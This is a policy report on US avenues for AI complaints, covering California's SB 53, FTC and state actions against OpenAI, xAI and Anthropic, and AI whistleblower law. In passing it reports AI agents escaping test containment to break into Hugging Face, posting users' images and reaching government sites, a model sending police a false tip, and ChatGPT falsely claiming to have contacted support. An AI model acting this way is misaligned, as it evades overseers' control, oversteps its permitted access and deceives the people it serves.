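Releasing a model without promised safeguards doesn't fit any of the four incident categories, even if it makes an incident more likely. Nobody claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had killed or injured anyone, or that it had deceived OpenAI. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for failing to comply with its own framework, but only the attorney general can enforce that rule, so the emergency office couldn't have penalised OpenAI.

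The law also forbids misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, it would probably have a better defence against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. A court would first have to decide what the framework required.

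SB 53 provides no form for complaints like this one and sets no deadline for answering them. Anyone can write to the attorney general, whose office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By contrast, the NRC gives a decision with reasons on nuclear petitions that pass its screening.

### What made the claim checkable

The Midas Project could make its case without inside information because OpenAI had published its commitments in the framework and announced the model's "high" rating. Under SB 53, breaking such a commitment has been a possible violation of the law since January. Before then, the same complaint would have been an accusation of hypocrisy, which might have embarrassed OpenAI but would have been hard for a regulator to act on.

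An investigator could work through the complaint much as the SEC should have worked through Markopolos's. The investigator would first compare the framework's wording with the explanation in the safety report, and could then ask OpenAI which safeguards were running on the day of the release and demand the results of the autonomy tests and the notes of the internal group that approved them. Earlier drafts of the framework might show whether OpenAI had always meant the two conditions to apply together.

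Outsiders can do this only where a company has made a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of SB 53 that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that promises to "take appropriate measures" is much safer from complaints than one that lists the measures, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. The November recommendations would reduce this problem by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

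### What has happened since February

Neither the attorney general nor a court has announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project has added to its allegations, and by September it had accused OpenAI of at least three violations in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

The newer allegations rest on a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. In it OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give it a tier from one to three for each:

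- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation; and
- loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports for these models included the tiers.

OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. This was an odd omission, because OpenAI had disclosed only weeks earlier that it had lost control of agents in testing.

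This second complaint seems stronger than the first because anyone can search a safety report and see that a tier is missing, even if they know nothing about long-range autonomy. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. OpenAI may have broken this rule if it assigned a tier for loss of control and kept it private, or failed to follow its framework if it never assigned one. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its other evaluations covered the same risk, which an investigator could check by asking to see them.

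The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns how the company secured and monitored its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes UK. None of them mentions GPT-5.3-Codex, so the lawsuit is apparently about a different matter from the complaint. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK, as well as court orders and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

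When the attorney general's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, it invited anyone with information about the break-in, or about similar cybersecurity "incidents or risks", to use its online form, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general repeated the request when he sued. His office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has shared information and engaged constructively. This invitation is more useful than the incident portal for somebody who has seen an AI agent break into a computer system, because nobody has to have been hurt.

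Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, but that its case also concerns the Hugging Face attack.

Groups that challenge a large AI company may need money for lawyers. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Johnston said the subpoena to his group demanded all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors had ties to its critics. The subpoenas weren't a response to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which came later, but they might discourage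 a smaller group from complaining. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation, but not outside critics.

### Complaints in Texas

Texas gives a consumer's complaint a legal effect that it doesn't have under SB 53. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Investigative Authority*, a complaint through the attorney general's online form that alleges a breach of the act allows him to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. He can ask for:

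- the system's purpose and intended use;
- the types of data used to train it, and what goes into and comes out of it;
- the measures the company uses to judge its performance, and its known limitations;
- how the company monitors it after release and protects users; and
- any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

One complaint is enough, as it nearly was in NHTSA's Smart Summon case, and the person who sends it doesn't need technical evidence. But the attorney general "may" issue a demand and doesn't have to. He also can't use this section to investigate a problem he has noticed himself unless someone complains.

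The Texas list includes performance measures, limitations and safeguards, so it would suit the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex well. But the Texas act has no equivalent of California's duty to follow a published safety framework, so the Midas Project's complaint would not have alleged a breach of the Texas act.

A separate Texas law requires the attorney general to run a web page for complaints about AI systems that allegedly violate people's constitutional rights, damage their livelihood or cause other unlawful harm. The complaints also go to the state's technology department, and the Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025) lets complainants ask the department for an explanation. California's incident portal offers nothing similar. An explanation could help someone who lost a state benefit because of an automated decision, for example, but would probably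 reveal little about a frontier developer's safety tests.

### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James set up the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the act. The unit will also enforce other AI safety laws and provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

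A specialist unit could help assess complaints like the Midas Project's, which a lawyer without technical help might find difficult. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that such a law's practical effect depends heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

It is less clear whether the RAISE Act will give the public its own way to report incidents. Crowell & Moring say the attorney general has encouraged complaints from AI industry employees, for whom New York has a whistleblower portal, but they describe no procedure for anyone else. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, City & State New York reported that legislators would rewrite it largely to match California's wording, so it may well include a similar incident form. If it also copies California's definition of an incident, few New Yorkers will have one to report. They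 can still send the attorney general an ordinary consumer complaint, and the new unit could help her staff investigate it.

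## How US consumer protection authorities came to act on chatbots and AI images

Anyone in the United States can also complain about an AI company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Some ChatGPT users did so in 2025, and the FTC and dozens of state attorneys general have since taken action against AI companies. It is hard to find a case where a user's complaint prompted the action. When the authorities give a source for their concerns, they mostly cite news reports, private lawsuits, research and the companies' own disclosures.

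### What the FTC does with complaints

The FTC stores consumers' reports in Consumer Sentinel, a database that only law enforcement agencies can use. The FTC says the database also includes reports from the Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that takes complaints about companies), industry members, nonprofits and more than 20 states.

A bank customer who complains to the CFPB usually gets a reply from the bank, but the FTC offers nothing similar. Its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* explains that the agency doesn't intervene in individual disputes, and that investigators use the reports it receives to spot trends and identify suspicious businesses. In FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, a spokesperson confirms that the agency doesn't respond to each complaint, and says complaints help it warn the public about fraud and decide what to investigate.

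The database received 6.5 million reports in 2024. Many concern fraud, to which people reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Looking for trends in the reports works well for fraud. If 10,000 people receive the same fake invoice, one case against the sender helps them more than 10,000 replies would. But this approach can miss serious harms that only a few people report, because they don't look like a trend.

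### What ChatGPT users reported

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, according to *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, an article by Gizmodo, which obtained the complaints through a freedom of information request. Some were about ordinary problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT websites. One person blamed a puppy's illness on ChatGPT's feeding advice, and another blamed burns on its instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

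Gizmodo printed eight of the 93 complaints, seven of which described psychological or emotional harm. It didn't count how many of the 93 complaints alleged serious harm. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia described staying awake for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT produced stories about assassination threats and, when asked, said they were real.

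FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Even if all had arrived in one year, they would have been about one in 30,000 of the reports in Consumer Sentinel. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and xAI didn't respond.

Neither outlet could verify the complaints. Like the reports about Essure, the complaints can't show that the product caused the harm, since someone who is already in crisis may turn to a chatbot. But an investigator could check what the chatbot wrote, and OpenAI's records might confirm the Utah mother's account. A subscriber in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have contacted human support staff and saved the subscriber's work. Another user said that ChatGPT still brought up their name and school after they had cleared its memory. These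 are specific claims that a product misled its customers, and it is the FTC's job to investigate such claims.

Other complaints would be much less useful. One person reported that ChatGPT had "admitted" it was programmed to deceive users, but a chatbot's description of its own design is poor evidence of how the company built it. Some people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services.

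The FTC's spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using any of these complaints to investigate an AI company.

### The 2025 orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, what they told parents, and how they made money from keeping users engaged. It used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so an order didn't mean that the FTC suspected a company of breaking the law.

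The announcement doesn't mention complaints. The orders focused on minors, but in the complaints Gizmodo printed, everyone who gave an age was 30 or older.

Others had been warning about harm to children. Two families sued Character Technologies over its Character.AI chatbots in December 2024, as 404 Media reported. Early the next year, the American Psychological Association asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that claimed to be therapists. It cited families' lawsuits, including one about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide, according to *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Four senators also wrote to Meta after 404 Media found chatbots on its platform posing as licensed therapists. These warnings match the orders more closely than the complaints do, but the FTC didn't credit them either.

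### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. It was the first such lawsuit by a state, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation of the company after reading ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025.

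The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has 128 footnotes, but doesn't cite a single complaint that a consumer sent to an authority. Its evidence includes:

- a New Yorker article about Altman, based on interviews with more than 100 people;
- lawsuits by bereaved families and a shooting victim's widow;
- academic studies of chatbots' effects on teenagers, medical decisions and critical thinking;
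- tests in which researchers from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, posed as teenagers; and
- statements by former OpenAI employees and by OpenAI itself, including a 2023 report that its GPT-4 model might give advice on committing crimes.

Individual users' experiences are central to Florida's case, but the state relied on lawyers and journalists to uncover them. The account of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, comes from a lawsuit that quotes the messages. By the time Florida used it, others had already obtained the evidence, picked out the important passages and connected them to a legal claim. A short complaint in Consumer Sentinel would have left all of that work to the government. Because of this reliance, people who can't interest a lawyer or a reporter are less likely to be noticed.

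OpenAI had responded to the criminal investigation by saying that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". The company called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool and said it worked continuously to improve safeguards, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October made similar claims about children and dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press report, notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that this version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had found the week before that some of the new protections didn't work as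 intended.

### Grok's images of women and children

In January 2026 people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised images, without the women's consent, and shared the images on the social network X. Some showed the women in underwear or naked, and Grok also produced sexual images of children. While Ofcom investigated in Britain, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand stronger action.

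The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Demands More Action from xAI to Stop Grok Chatbot* attributes her concern to "reports" that Grok had created and shared such images. It doesn't mention complaints from the women pictured, though some may well have complained.

xAI had already announced changes to Grok, but the attorneys general thought they were not enough. They asked the company to explain how it would stop Grok from producing the images, delete existing ones, suspend the users responsible and report them to the authorities. They also wanted X users to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures. One demand was for xAI to make sure its new safeguards actually reduced the number of images, and hadn't just put the feature behind a paywall.

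The attorneys general needed much less help from victims here than in a case about a private conversation. People had posted the images in public, so officials could see them without a subpoena, and anyone with an account could test whether xAI's changes worked. The case also didn't depend on a disputed theory of harm, because creating or sharing sexual images of children is a crime, and various state and federal laws forbid making intimate images of adults without their consent. The letter wasn't legally binding, but the attorneys general who signed it can investigate and sue.

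### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the investigation had been under way for months. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that it had begun "this summer". The FTC declined to give further details.

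| When in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer, exact date not public | The FTC began its investigation |
| Late September | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted users' images online and accessed US government websites |
| September 30 | The FTC confirmed the investigation |
| Mid-October | The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |

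The investigation may have started before or after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the dates can't show whether one led to the other. The disclosures in late September came too late to have prompted it, though they may have influenced what the FTC asked for in October.

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to two of its models, while California's account refers to hundreds of agents. The two accounts are compatible because one model can run many agents at once. In September Altman said the attack was still the most serious example of unexpected behaviour the company had seen.

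The incidents disclosed in September affected consumers more directly. OpenAI's agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from a training dataset and posted them on other websites at least 53 times, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The agents had also downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's health statistics agency. OpenAI said its models accessed only public information on the SEC and US Census Bureau websites and didn't compromise the government's systems.

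Anthropic had incidents too. Its models had tried to get into government websites, and one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC also takes tips from the public, so false tips written by AI models could become a problem for it too.

The FTC sent each company more than 50 pages of demands. They covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A central question was whether the companies had taken reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable model behaviour, including unauthorised actions during testing. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. Deutscher expected it to scrutinise METR, which had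 helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack and was reviewing Anthropic's incidents. METR may have detailed evidence about both companies that consumers could not provide.

The FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023. That March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, had asked it to halt new commercial versions of OpenAI's GPT models until the company had suitable safeguards, according to Fortune (2023). CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023) presents the investigation as a result of the group's complaint, which is plausible. But Michigan Public (2023) reported that the FTC's letter to OpenAI cited a bug, disclosed by the company itself, that had let some users see other people's chat histories. CAIDP had also drawn on OpenAI's own papers and safety reports. A company's disclosures can therefore help its critics as well as the regulator,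 which may discourage companies from publishing more than the law requires.

### False safety claims and harm to users

Florida's complaint sets out what the state must prove under its consumer law. A practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh. Florida's courts also accept an older, vaguer definition of unfairness that covers immoral or oppressive conduct. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

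As with safety frameworks, specific claims are the easiest to check. OpenAI has advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and outsiders can test this claim by opening an account as a teenager. Its statement that safety is "core to our mission" would be much harder to disprove.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week. It cites an employee's remark that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. If the case proceeds, the state could demand the test records, which would resolve much of the dispute. Consumer law can therefore reach a developer's internal safety work indirectly. California's SB 53 is more direct, because breaching a safety framework is a violation even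 if no customer was misled.

Harm to users, such as the posting of their images, can be unlawful even if the company never promised to prevent it. The FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. Users who left on the setting that lets OpenAI train on their chats were unlikely to expect an AI agent to post their photographs on another website, though OpenAI could argue that they could have avoided this by opting out.

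These laws can also make companies change their products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media.

### Unreleased models

Consumer law is much harder to apply to a model that no consumer has used. Florida's law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" something of value. Training a model inside a company doesn't obviously count. Florida also accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product, but it says the defect exists when ChatGPT leaves the company's control and reaches users.

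The law is more useful if a test goes wrong and harms someone outside the company. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for the damage if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack. Federal law also covers practices likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so the FTC may not have to wait for a victim if a company repeatedly runs tests with weak containment. The FTC would find it harder to act on a model that stays securely inside the company but could help someone build a weapon if stolen.

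Arkansas and Florida are trying to extend their laws to AI development itself. Arkansas wants limits on advanced AI testing and self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. On September 28, Florida asked its court for a temporary order against developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The 39-page motion cites the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, adds that the state also relied on incidents involving government websites.

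Florida's lawyers emphasized Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. They wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that Florida was happy to oblige. This is a weak legal argument, because an executive can want rules for the whole industry without admitting that his own company has broken Florida's consumer law. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

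## Warnings from people inside AI companies

Consumer law hardly applies to a model that the company never releases, but the people who train and test it work with it every day. They may also know which tests managers cancelled and what the published safety report left out. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries and internal audits 16.5 percent. Koch founded AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, but the estimate comes from a 2018 law review article.

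Whistleblowing about fraud is a weaker guide to AI safety, because whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Fraud is illegal, but many of the dangers that AI researchers fear involve no illegal act.

### Dangers that break no law

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its model can help someone make a biological weapon after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around the safeguards). The company releases the model anyway, and one of the testers wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower law would protect the tester only if the release violated a law or regulation.

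That law is otherwise strong. It covers employees of private companies who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It also matters most here, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not for AI.

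Workers who report a danger that breaks no law may also be held liable for revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester in LawAI's example would probably have to describe confidential test results and couldn't count on this immunity.

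Lawmakers could use a broader standard that already exists. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois and New York use similar wording for all employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts applying this standard have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

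### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI whistleblowers first came to public attention over contracts. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even over facts that were already public. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

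OpenAI apologised after journalists reported on the agreements, and promised to remove the provisions from future contracts. Lawyers for some current and former employees argued in a letter to the SEC that the agreements violated its rule against impeding whistleblowers. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about confidentiality agreements and about whistleblower laws that didn't cover the risks they were worried about.

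The dispute led OpenAI to change its contracts, but the law governing them stayed the same. LawAI notes that US courts usually let adults sign away their rights. A court may refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk $2 million on that possibility.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers and later led work on tools for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of data. In a suit filed in a California state court, he alleges that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning about Grok. Financial Express reported the main allegations:

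- Kim told executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, and could help spread weapons of mass destruction.
- His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded Elon Musk's instructions to set up safety processes and told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway."
- Ba tried to misrepresent figures about a coding model to avoid an audit that EU rules required.
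- In mid-September 2025 Kim was due to present his safety findings to the team, but Ba dismissed him before he could.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when Financial Express published its report. xAI had apologised after Grok compared itself to Hitler in an earlier incident, and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users.

xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, so he is relying on California's older whistleblower laws. That probably explains why the suit refers so often to unlawful acts. The alleged attempt to avoid an audit may help him more than his warnings about weapons, even though the weapons are the greater danger, because the audit was allegedly a legal requirement.

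Kim complained inside the company and then went to court. He wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke whistleblower law. The court will therefore have to decide why xAI dismissed him, and could rule for him without deciding whether Grok was safe. A safety reviewer would instead start with the disputed figures and the findings Kim never presented.

### The dismissal of an OpenAI executive

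Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up. Ganz and Koch suggest two rules for such cases. The first would treat any dismissal within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Under the second, a worker would only have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed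 the worker anyway. These rules would make retaliation easier to prove, but also make it riskier for a company to dismiss someone who had complained and separately behaved badly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

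On October 5 he testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said that companies don't know how to prevent models from developing their own goals, and that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified.

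Coxon's statement attracted far more attention than a confidential report could have. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Several other current and former AI employees have since voiced similar concerns. How much of this Coxon caused is unclear, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many people that summer.

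A safety reviewer could make less use of his statements. His most striking claim was a forecast, which no inspector can verify. He had also been at Anthropic for only about four months, so his criticism of OpenAI drew on more experience. But he also claimed that the companies lack reliable methods of control, and a reviewer could usefully ask each company what methods it has and how it tested them.

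The council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that they could face subpoenas. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with its subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of the four companies that appeared could quantify the worst-case risk.

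### SB 53's protection for workers

California's SB 53, the law behind the state's incident portal, protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. The protection applies to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

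SB 53 protects two kinds of report. An employee can report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as narrowly here as it does for incidents. An employee can also report that the company has violated SB 53. For example, if OpenAI had never assessed a model for loss of control, despite promising to in its framework, a safety employee who knew this could report it without having to show that anyone might die.

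Critics object to several of these limits:

- **Too few workers qualify.** The bill as introduced covered contractors, but the final law does not. Ganz and Koch think that good laws should also cover outside organisations that evaluate models, which would include the assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **The harm has to be enormous.** Sayidali and colleagues prefer the "substantial and specific danger" standard without a minimum number of deaths.
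- **The cause of the harm matters.** LawAI imagined a model that gives excellent advice on attacks with conventional explosives. It was discussing an earlier draft, but the final law also lists specific causes, and conventional explosives would probably fall outside them.

Winshell (2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong. Any employee can report a breach of a published safety commitment under California's general whistleblower law, because such a breach can now violate SB 53. This helps engineers outside the safety teams more than SB 53's own protections do. But neither law would have protected Coxon's post on X. If he had gone to the attorney general instead, he probably wouldn't have been a covered employee under SB 53, because he was a pre-training researcher.

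### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI workers nationwide broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. The table compares it with the two California laws.

| | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
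| Protected subjects | Violations of any law or regulation | Dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology; violations of federal law involving AI; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Reports to | A government agency or the employer | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague able to deal with the problem | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
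| Main remedies | Compensation and legal fees | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The bill would give workers six years to bring a claim and stop employers from using an employment contract to force them into private arbitration. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it also covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version. This summary of the bill relies mainly on the Legal 500 article and Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

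Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that agents could escape from the test environment, and had warned the government before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had promised better containment in its safety framework, California's general law would probably have protected the engineer. If it hadn't, the engineer would have needed a safety role and good reason to expect a catastrophe to be protected. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so the company's lawyers could have argued that expecting one was unreasonable. Under the federal bill, the engineer would only have needed to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific.

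The bill has made little progress. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but another committee has jurisdiction over the bill. 22 groups sent that committee's chairman a letter of support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November.

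The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of its six original sponsors are Democrats, so somebody will probably reintroduce the bill.

A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter opposed the whole bill, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so it doesn't show that the White House objected to protecting whistleblowers.

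### New York's portal

On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's confidential whistleblower portal. According to Mondaq, her office can already act on some of these reports under New York's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and the attorney general's general power to enforce the law. From January she can also enforce the RAISE Act.

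New York is a good place to report a danger that breaks no law, because the state's whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety. However, most employees of frontier developers work in California. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to New York Attorney General Letitia James, but California's SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only if they go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company. The engineer would be safer reporting to California's attorney general first.

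### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

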